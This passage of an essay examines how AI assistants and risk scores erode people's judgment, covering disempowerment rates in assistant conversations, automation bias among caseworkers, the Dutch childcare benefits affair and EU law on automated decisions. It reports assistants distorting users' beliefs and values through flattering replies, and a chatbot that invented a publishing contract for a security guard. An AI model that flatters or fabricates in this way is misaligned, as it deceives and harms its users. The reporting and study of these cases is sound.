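Each conversation was rated none, mild, moderate or severe. Among the severe ratings, reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but still above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about society and culture or about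 health. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

To look for a trend, they classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise occurred within the high-risk subjects too, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. The data are not enough to tell whether it came from the new Claude models released around that time, users becoming more willing to confide in an assistant, or a change in who left ratings.

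Users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment than to conversations in general. This fits the finding that people like flattering replies, but it does not prove that they like being disempowered. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Ratings also differed according to whether users could see the harm. Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted against her own values, but above average in those with signs that she had adopted a false belief. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later said "it wasn't me", while most of those who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. In the December sample, signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs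 of a regretted action in 0.018 per cent. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgment, but they could confirm one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

All these rates are rough. The researchers checked their classifier against human ratings, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human one, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe reality distortion it reported. Undercounting is also likely, since the initial screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Other assistants and newer versions of Claude may behave differently.

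A deeper problem is that the percentages measure potential. They show where people hand over judgments, which is useful to know, but not how often people lose anything by it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that doctors also have disempowerment potential, because they control both treatment and what patients understand about it. Someone who asks for help with a break-up message may send it unchanged because it says exactly what she meant. The rating scheme also treats an assistant as safest when it offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values. But many people want a friend who will sometimes tell them plainly that they are wrong, and a frank answer may help them see what they care about.

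### Designing against the losses

Buijsman and colleagues think designers can prevent much of the damage. To make failures easier to notice, they suggest warning users when a case is unlike the data the system learned from, and showing them evidence the system ignores. For example, NarxCare, which scores patients for opioid misuse, can count painkillers bought for a pet, so a separate program could point out prescriptions from vets.

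They put more weight on giving people a task other than correcting the AI, because a person who mainly corrects gets little practice and her attention wanders. In one study they cite, consultants who let a language model write the first draft of a report did 23 per cent worse at problem-solving than those who wrote it themselves. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and either could send a woman for more tests. Screening became more sensitive and more efficient, and the radiologist kept reading scans as before. The woman with the job offer could do something similar by writing down her reasons for and against moving before she asks the assistant.

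Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people who have to share a task with AI regularly practise without it, as pilots practise flying by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule such sessions and record doctors' performance with and without AI separately. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors maintain their competence as well as how they acquire it. Training with AI is not always harmful. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports that it improved their later colonoscopies.

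To protect users' values, Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", meaning deliberate interruptions that make users reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values. The second suggestion could defeat the first, because an assistant adapted to a user's values will seldom give her a reason to question them. It may also adapt to her habits rather than to what she would endorse on reflection. Buijsman and colleagues accept that personalised systems raise privacy and bias problems, and that researchers have yet to establish how well friction works.

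### Letting a system choose

Suppose the woman is tired of deciding. She tells the assistant to manage her savings, plan her meals, choose which invitations she accepts and eventually decide whether she moves. She knows how well it has served other people, nobody has pressured her, and she can cancel at any time.

Dworkin's account suggests that the woman is exercising self-determination. He argued that Odysseus's men helped him live as he wished when they followed his order to tie him to the mast, which let him hear the sirens without steering towards them. The woman also has limited time, and if she never thinks about investments again, she may have more attention for her mother. Buijsman and colleagues agree that dependence in one task often increases a person's autonomy overall, and Sharma and colleagues likewise deny that deference is disempowering in itself. Anyone who forbade her to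 delegate would be replacing her judgment with their own.

Marina Oshana, another philosopher of autonomy, would answer that a person can autonomously choose a life of obedience but would then live without autonomy, which she understands as actual control over how one lives. John Stuart Mill reasoned similarly about people who sell themselves into slavery, holding that nobody could be "free not to be free". The woman's case is milder because she can cancel, but cancelling takes abilities that the arrangement may weaken. She has to notice that something is wrong, have some idea of what she would do instead, and trust herself to do it. After several years, she might never feel able to cancel even though she still has the right to.

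Each answer seems correct for a different version of the case. With her savings, she can tell the assistant what the money is for and how much risk she will accept, and later compare the results with those instructions. She still sets the goal and delegates only the means. Whether to live near her mother is partly a question of what kind of daughter she wants to be. If the assistant settles that too, she has no instructions of her own to judge its choice against. A fair test of whether she still governs her life through the assistant is whether, after a year, she could conclude that it had chosen badly, on grounds that did not come from it. If she could not, she has surrendered that part of her life, even though she did so willingly.

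The test also allows some delegation of personal matters. A person may reasonably let an assistant pick her holiday because she enjoys surprises, and she will know whether she enjoyed this one. Odysseus gave up control only while his ship passed the Sirens, a danger he had identified in advance. An open-ended arrangement needs a set end point, such as a date on which it lapses unless the person renews it.

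Some of her possible losses would be easy to notice. She would see a bad investment in her bank statement, and she might regret a message as soon as she had sent it, though she could not unsend it. She would discover a lost skill the first time she tried to plan a month's spending alone, and practice would probably restore most of it, as the evidence from the Norwegian doctors modestly suggests. Missed options would be harder to notice because nobody would remind her of the invitations she had declined, and some would not come again. She might notice her dependence on the company only when it raised its price or changed the assistant. She could limit that dependence by keeping her own records and occasionally trying another service.

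A false belief can feel just like a true one, so she would probably need another person or an independent source to correct it. Buijsman and colleagues think changed values are the hardest loss to detect and repair, because the person has to judge the change with the values she has now. If the assistant had gradually taught her to care less about her mother, she might look back and feel only that she used to be sentimental. She could guard against this by writing down what she cares about and why before she hands anything over, then rereading it a year later. If she no longer agreed with it, she would know that she had changed, though she would still have to work out whether she had learned something or drifted.

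## How officials and professionals lose discretion to a system, and how they can keep it

A woman can let an assistant plan her life because those decisions are hers to give away, but a caseworker who lets a risk score settle a claim gives away a decision about someone else. She may do this without being ordered to. An office can have an official sign every decision and still arrange her work so that she rarely makes one herself.

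### Why institutions give officials discretion

Lawmakers leave officials some choice mainly because, as Hart argued, nobody can write a rule for every case in advance. The choice also leaves room for mercy. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how cameras and fixed fines ended both practices. The fine is now the same for everyone, including a driver who could not have known the limit. Finally, a claimant can ask an official why she refused him and tell her what she overlooked, and sometimes she will change her mind.

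The same freedom allows officials to be unfair. Bovens and Zouridis also describe the Dutch office that once awarded student grants, where officials gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Michael Lipsky, who studied officials of this kind, thought they faced a paradox because they must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. The Dutch examples are stronger evidence against discretion where a rule can settle the question than where no rule is adequate. Parental income, for instance, is a better guide to a student's need than a glance out of the window. But if the benefits office replaced the caseworker's judgment with a fixed list of good reasons, it would treat claimants consistently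 and refuse anyone whose good reason was not on the list.

### From the caseworker to the designer

Officials in the student grants office lost their discretion gradually and without much debate. At first they knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. In the mid-1960s the office installed computers to store records and print decisions. Printing standard letters required standard categories, which in turn required standard questions. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

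Bovens and Zouridis call the first arrangement a street-level bureaucracy. They call the second, in which officials work through a computer that shapes or makes the decision, a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles ordinary cases entirely, and the staff mostly build the software, manage it or answer questions about it. The designers now have much of the discretion that officials used to have, because they must decide what a vague term in the law means before a computer can apply it. For example, the designers of the student grants software had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading harms every student the rule covers, rather than only those on one official's list, until somebody sues.

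*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands a computer made 77 per cent of decisions on child benefit in 2014 and about 90 per cent of those on the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Data analysts now exercise discretion alongside system designers, since they help to determine which cases count as risky.

Officials still have some control through the data they enter. A caseworker who thinks the score is unfair might record "statements received" when all she has is a photograph of a bank balance. The claimant then gets his money, but nobody can review her judgment because she recorded it as ordinary data. Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, concluded that computers hide officials' discretion instead of moving it elsewhere.

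Sharing a decision between an official and software may be worse than leaving it entirely to either one. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson in which legal quality improved when software fully supported a decision. Most errors occurred where the software's support was incomplete, because officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level office may be the least desirable of their three types of office. The study concerned software that applied written rules, so its findings may not carry over to software that makes predictions. But a caseworker who uses a risk score also works in a screen-level office, and her software covers only part of the question she has to answer.

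### How authority shrinks to a signature

Suppose the benefits office tells its staff that the score is only advice, but sets up the screen so that any claim scoring above 80 opens with "refuse" already selected. The caseworker can change this with two clicks, but she now asks whether she has enough reason to depart from the recommendation, instead of whether the claimant should have the money.

The office also wants to prevent favouritism, so it requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every departure from the score, but not for following it. A decision takes her 10 minutes if she follows the score and 40 if she departs from it. She has 450 working minutes a day. If the office expects 24 decisions a day, she has time for seven departures. At 36 decisions she has time for three, and at 42 for one. The quota therefore limits how many people she can help in a day, whatever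 is in their files.

Fear of blame also pushes her to follow the score. If she pays a false claim that scored 82, her name is on the justification. If she refuses an honest claimant, she did what the system recommended, and nobody will find out about the mistake unless he appeals. If she weighs only the blame, and minds the first kind ten times as much as the second, she will depart from the score only when she is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure that it is wrong. If she thought only of the claimant and the public, and the two mistakes were equally serious, 50 per cent would be enough.

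She also sees only the number, not what produced it, and she seldom learns what happened to the people she refused. Seeing the number can even change what she thinks the decision is about. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions on bail and sentencing. Those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) similarly observes that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility.

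Each of these measures has an innocent purpose. Defaults save time, and written justifications make it harder to do favours for friends. A manager could introduce all of them without intending to take the decision away from the caseworker.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

Governments commonly promise that a human will oversee the system. Green examined 41 policy documents that promise or recommend such oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Others require that an official be free to overrule it. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which means that officials can overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

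Green argues that none of these provides reliable protection. An official who clicks "approve" without reading anything satisfies the ban on solely automated decisions. Freedom to overrule the system helps only if people use it in the right cases, and Green cites evidence that most do not. American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. It is also odd for an agency to buy software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then ask the same staff to notice when it predicts badly.

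In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

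The promise of human oversight also lets agencies use a system and then play down its role when people object or it makes a mistake. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

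*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, although she had little control over it, and so protects the system. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room and that managers had tolerated a clogged pipe for weeks.

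The caseworker could easily end up in the same position. If she refuses an honest man after ten minutes with his file, investigators will find her name on the letter, but they may not ask who set the quota.

Green's argument is strongest against oversight that exists only on paper. It does not show that officials can never oversee a system well, and Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Some of the judges who detained more people than the score recommended may have disagreed about how much risk the public should accept rather than predicted badly, though that would not excuse the racial disparity. Green's advice to rebuild an algorithm that ignores relevant considerations also assumes that someone can list them all beforehand. He does not want to leave decisions to software, however, and proposes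 that an agency justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public review and approve it before anyone uses it. The benefits office should therefore test its caseworkers' oversight as carefully as it tests the score.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96 per cent for those with low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so a parent may have to return money she has already spent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some lost their jobs or homes. The government fell over the affair in January 2021. The software, the officials and the law each had a different role in the affair, though people often cite it as a case of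 an algorithm ruining lives.

**The software determined which applicants the staff checked.** From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency ran a risk model every month on new and amended applications for childcare and rent benefits, and sent the highest-scoring ones to its staff. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch, and foreigners received higher scores. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for using nationality data unlawfully, including in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

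Officials, not the model, made every decision on entitlement. The agency's study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) describes how staff handled the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. Amnesty International reports that selection immediately suspended a parent's payments. The agency says that only new applicants had to wait, and that existing payments continued at the old rate until an official had finished handling the application. If Amnesty is right, the software could stop a family's payments before anyone had opened the file.

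**Officials handled the checks badly.** They could not see what had produced a score. They asked parents for more evidence, but often did not answer when parents asked what was missing. In a sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected, staff sent 448 letters asking for information. They received no complete reply in 221 cases. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those, although the law required one before they stopped a payment.

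The agency compared these files with 600 others that it had selected because the benefit was large. In the comparison group, staff sent reminders in only 14 of 197 such cases. On this evidence, staff treated the parents the model had picked no worse than other parents under investigation, and treated both groups poorly. The main exception was a flag that sent all of a parent's future changes to an official. Staff attached it to 233 of the model's 600 childcare cases and 186 of the others. Two outside professors checked the study, but the agency was investigating itself, and it did not reassess whether any individual decision had been right.

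**Law and policy made small errors ruinous.** The authorities could reclaim everything a parent had received over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share of the fees. A mother who had received €12,000 and still owed the nursery €200 might have to repay the whole €12,000. If officials had labelled her a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the authorities presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and she lost the right to pay in instalments. That rule used a threshold to speed up the paperwork and involved no prediction. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection.

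Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the applications that the model selected. This figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because a missing signature or an unanswered letter could count as a success. It also indicates that staff did not simply obey the model, since they left the benefit unchanged or increased it in the other cases. They could disagree about whether a parent had made a mistake, but they had little room to decide that the mistake did not matter.

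The model selected more than 80,000 people, and by early 2024 the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the affair. It had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so most victims seem to have been harmed without the model selecting them. Amnesty International called in 2026 for a ban on risk profiling. The extra suspicion of foreigners was a serious wrong in itself, and the Dutch agency would have avoided it by choosing files by lottery. But a parent whose file was drawn would have faced the same demand for €12,000.

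### What the remedies gain and cost

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they can rely on the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people. Participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They over-relied less than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. Green counts such designs among the more promising ideas.

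Newer experiments, like the one with hotel reviews, often require a first judgment from every participant, so they cannot show how much it helps. A first judgment may also have a drawback, since people who have committed to a wrong answer may cling to it.

The caseworker with 100 claims, whose R1 (switching to right advice) was 0.8 and whose R2 (resisting wrong advice) was 0.4, can serve as a test. Suppose that judging first makes her more stubborn, so that both figures become 0.7:

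| Correct decisions per 100 claims | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 80 | 96 |
| She sees the advice first | 80 | 91.2 |
| She judges first | 81 | 89 |

Judging first gains her one correct decision with the weaker system and loses her about two with the stronger one. If each first judgment takes 10 minutes, that one extra correct decision takes 1,000 minutes, or more than two working days. On questions of fact, judging first is a slow remedy that can do harm when the system is very good. It is easier to justify on a question such as whether the man had a good reason, where the office wants her judgment for its own sake.

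The office could instead withhold advice when the system is unsure. Suppose the weaker system is confident about 70 claims and gets 65 right, and is unsure about 30 and gets 15 right. The caseworker follows it on the 70 and decides the other 30 unaided, getting 20 right. The total rises from 80 to 85. Each unaided decision takes her 35 minutes instead of 10, so the five extra correct decisions take 750 more minutes, or 150 each. This is a much better trade-off, but the office would have to check two things. First, the caseworker must do better than the system on the claims it is unsure about. If she got only 12 of the 30 right, the total would fall to 77. Second, the system must be unsure about the claims it is likely to get wrong. If it were confidently wrong about people with irregular hours, it would keep giving advice where that advice does the most harm. Staff may also resent getting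 no help with the hardest files.

Feedback on outcomes could help a benefits official with every later claim, as it may have helped the people whom Shaw and Nave paid for right answers. Her office cannot give that feedback immediately, and its ordinary records rarely show which refused claims were honest. To find out, it would have to reopen some refusals at random. If it refuses 2,000 claims a year, reopening 100 of them at three hours each would take 300 hours. If 10 of the 100 turn out to be wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5 and 18 per cent, or 100 to 360 people a year.

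The last remedy is to give caseworkers time to depart from the score and to protect them when they do. Cutting the quota from 42 decisions a day to 24 would require 75 per cent more caseworkers. It would be cheaper to require the same paperwork for both choices. If the office asks for one written sentence either way and drops the supervisor's approval, following the score might take 13 minutes and departing from it 20. At 30 decisions a day, the caseworker would then have time for eight departures instead of five. The office could also promise not to discipline her for a departure that proves wrong if she recorded an honest reason. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) also want overseers to have real authority to question a system's output. They accept that review causes delay, so they would match the amount of oversight to the risk.

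Protecting officials' discretion takes time, and it protects their prejudice as well as their good judgment. The office would need to compare officials' departures from the system for men and women, and for citizens and foreigners. Otherwise, it might return to the prejudice of the officials who thought that women should sew.

### Redesigning the caseworker's procedure

Green proposes that software should have a smaller part in a decision the more discretion the decision needs and the less trustworthy the software is. But a single claim contains several questions that need different amounts of discretion. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, separates such questions using the example of a health inspector who finds bad fruit in a shop. She has to judge whether the fruit counts as rotten, and then choose whether to close the shop, fine the owner or publicise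 the case. Covilla thinks AI can properly assist with discretion where the question depends on correlations, such as which fruit sellers to inspect. German law is stricter and forbids fully automated decisions wherever the official has discretion.

The claim for help with the rent divides up in a similar way:

| Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Are his wages below the income limit? | Software, unless he or the caseworker disputes the figures |
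| Which bank statements are missing? | Software, on the same condition |
| How closely does the claim resemble past false claims? | Software, as advice only |
| Did he have a good reason for the gap? | The caseworker |
| Should he wait six weeks when the rent is due in two? | The caseworker |
| How many honest claimants may the office delay to catch one false claim? | The head of the office, publicly and in writing |

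If a file is complete and the income is clearly below the limit, the software can approve payment at once. It should never refuse anyone by itself, because a refusal may depend on something that the file leaves out. The caseworker would handle this man's claim as follows:

1. The software adds up his wages and reports that the statements for April and May are missing. It does not show her the score.
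2. She telephones him and asks why. He tells her that his bank closed his account in March and that he was paid in cash until June. She records a provisional decision and one sentence explaining it.
3. The screen then shows the facts that raised his score, with the page for each, and how often scores like his have been right for people with irregular hours. A payslip that contradicts his story would be a reason to change her mind. The number 82 may be a reason to look for such a payslip, but it has no bearing on whether a closed account is a good excuse.
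4. If she still has doubts, she asks for the one document that would resolve them, such as the bank's letter, and pays him in the meantime if the regulations allow it.
5. She decides and signs. A colleague who has not seen the score rereads a random sample of her files, whether or not she followed it.

If 60 of every 100 claims need only a quick check of about 8 minutes and the other 40 need the full 35-minute procedure, the average is just under 19 minutes per claim. At that rate, a caseworker can decide about 24 claims a day. An office that requires 42 a day cannot follow this procedure, and it should not tell the public that a caseworker considers every claim.

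Even a good procedure will not fit every case. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let officials depart from the rules when the result would be plainly unjust. Such a clause might have protected the mother who owed her nursery €200. They also recommend panels of citizens who report the software's recurring errors.

The office then has to find out whether its caseworkers' discretion is real. The override rate, or the share of recommendations that they reject, is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claims with a system that is wrong on 75 of them, and staff in each override it 50 times:

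| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that were right | 35 | 20 |
| Overrides that were wrong | 15 | 30 |
| System errors that staff missed | 40 | 55 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 55 | 85 |

Two offices each have an override rate of 5 per cent. Staff in the first removed a net 20 errors, while staff in the second added a net 10. When the only choice is to pay or refuse, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. A manager who set a target for the override rate would therefore encourage staff to overrule the system at random. To measure correctness, an office must have someone recheck a sample of the decisions in which staff followed the system, as well as the overrides.

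A short time per case is a useful warning sign. If caseworkers typically spend 90 seconds on refusals that the system recommended, and the files run to twelve pages, they are not reading the files. A long time is weaker evidence that they are using their own judgment, since someone may spend half an hour writing a defence of the option already selected on the screen.

These figures can't be used to grade a caseworker's judgment of whether a closed bank account is a good reason, but the office can test whether the system's score influences that judgment. It can give two groups of caseworkers the same invented file as an exercise, with a score of 20 for one group and 82 for the other, and ask only whether the claimant had a good reason. If 30 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the second answer no, the score is influencing their answers to a question it wasn't designed to address.

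## What people can demand when a system helps decide about them

A caseworker who sees a claimant's risk score can at least decide how much weight to give it. The claimant, who needs help with his rent, did not ask for the score, may never have heard of it, and cannot take his claim to a competing office. His protection therefore depends largely on what he can demand from the office. He might demand to be told about the score, to have it explained, to have a person reconsider his claim, to contest the result, or to have his claim decided without the score.

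### What each demand protects

People first need to be told that a system is being used, because they can't question a score they don't know about. A vague notice, such as a line on a website stating that the office "may use automated tools", is of little use. Even a clear notice may not help if answers to people's questions come too late. European data protection law normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request for information, so a claimant with thirty days to appeal may have to write his appeal before he knows what counted against him.

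An explanation can show a claimant how to get a better result next time or give him grounds for objecting to this one. "With statements for April and May, your score would have been 35" helps him get a better result. "With regular hours, your score would have been 35" may support an objection, but it doesn't help him improve the result because he cannot change the hours he worked last spring. If an office mentioned only facts a claimant could change, it would never tell a foreigner that his nationality had counted against him in the score.

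Human review lets a person mention facts that their file leaves out. It doesn't protect them if the reviewer has the same file, score and quota as the first caseworker.

Contesting a decision goes further than asking for a review, because the office has to answer the person's reasons. But many people never contest a decision. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 100 people money they are owed, half of them appeal, and four in five of those win. Sixty people still go without the money, and the 40 who win may have waited months for it.

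A right to refuse the score would give the claimant a choice he never had, but an office can easily offer this right in a form nobody can use.

### Choices that exist only on paper

Suppose the application form has a box for people who do not want software to assess them. Applicants who tick it wait twelve weeks for an answer instead of three days. The claimant's rent is due in two weeks, so he leaves the box blank, and the office records that he agreed to be assessed by software.

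Ji calls the deceptive appearance of a meaningful choice "the illusion of opting". "Opting" comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions that transform a life and are hard to undo. People opt when they face such a decision as their own and know what they are giving up, and they drift when they enter a future through inertia or procedure. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting, because accepting a recommendation, complying with it or failing to appeal looks like a decision from outside.

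Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poetry between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a real address to sign it. Nobody came, because the chatbot had invented the contract. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. He could have closed the chat at any time, but he chose to continue without knowing that the offer was false.

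Ji makes two criticisms of existing research that apply to the claimant. The first is that work on human oversight mostly asks whether the caseworker uses the system well, when it is more important to ask whether the person she is judging has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. The second is that work on recourse, meaning what a person can do to reverse a decision, usually starts after someone else has fixed the goal. This criticism has less force here because the claimant knows he wants his rent paid. It would apply better to an unemployed person whom a system steers towards one career.

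The idea is also hard to apply. Ji holds that the illusion can arise even when people have many options and feel no pressure, so it is unclear what would count as a real choice. For a right to refuse, it may be enough to ask the simpler question of whether someone in the claimant's position could take the alternative without losing what he applied for, which the box on the form does not allow.

### When a score counts as a decision

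The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or when the person has explicitly consented.

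The word "solely" seems to let an organisation escape the rule by having an employee sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

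The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned as follows:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA's software calculated that probability automatically.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

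The court also worried that a narrower reading would leave OQ unable to get an explanation of the score from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

Scores of this kind are therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it, so it also protects people who have never heard of the score. A national law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

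The judgment leaves room for dispute about other scores. The court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, as the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. A benefits office could argue that its caseworkers behave differently. Frequent agreement with a score does not by itself show that caseworkers defer to it. If a score is right in 96 of every 100 cases, a careful caseworker who reads every file will agree with it nearly every time, as will one who reads none. A court would learn more from an experiment in which caseworkers judged the same file with different scores attached.

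It is also uncertain how far the ruling covers an office that runs its own software. Such an office has the score and the means to explain it, so there is less reason to worry that a claimant will have nobody to ask. But the court's three steps do not require two separate organisations, and a claimant could reasonably argue that they apply to his case.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A draft from the Council, which represents member states' governments, dropped the change in early 2026. The change would have mattered more to borrowers than to benefit claimants, who have no contract with the benefits office.

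### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The credit company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to a Vienna court, the information she received suggested her credit was good. The court appointed an expert, who thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. He also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

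The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set a different standard. It confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and based this on their right to contest it, since people cannot argue properly against reasons they do not understand. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how the data led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must meet this standard even if its system is complicated.

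The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The claimant, for example, would learn what his score would have been with two more bank statements. Such an explanation can be very useful, but the company chooses which facts to vary. "With €300 more a month, you would have passed" and "At your previous address, you would have passed" could both be true of the same person, and a company might prefer to mention only the first.

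A clear explanation can also be false. Most customers could not have understood the expert's list, but it was meant to let CK verify what the company told her. Under the CJEU's approach, she gets a clearer explanation but less information to check it against. If the Vienna court finds that the company's account differed from the rating that led to the refusal, the company must explain why. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

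Both women waited more than five years. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU gave its judgment in her case in December 2023. Their persistence helps later applicants, but a claimant with two weeks to pay his rent could not have waited that long.

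### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions help little if a caseworker really made the decision and the score only influenced her. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers such cases. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. A system on the list that profiles individuals counts as high-risk even if it only prepares a decision for someone else.

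Article 14 of the Act requires a supplier to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Being aware of the bias does not remove it, however.

*Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes with a short summary, sets duties for the organisation that uses the system. A benefits office must:

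- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- use only systems that appear in the EU's register;
- tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the office should tell people what the system is for, what type of decisions it makes, and that they have a right to an explanation. None of these duties entitles the claimant to have a second person review his case. The oversight requirements protect him only if the office and its regulator take them seriously.

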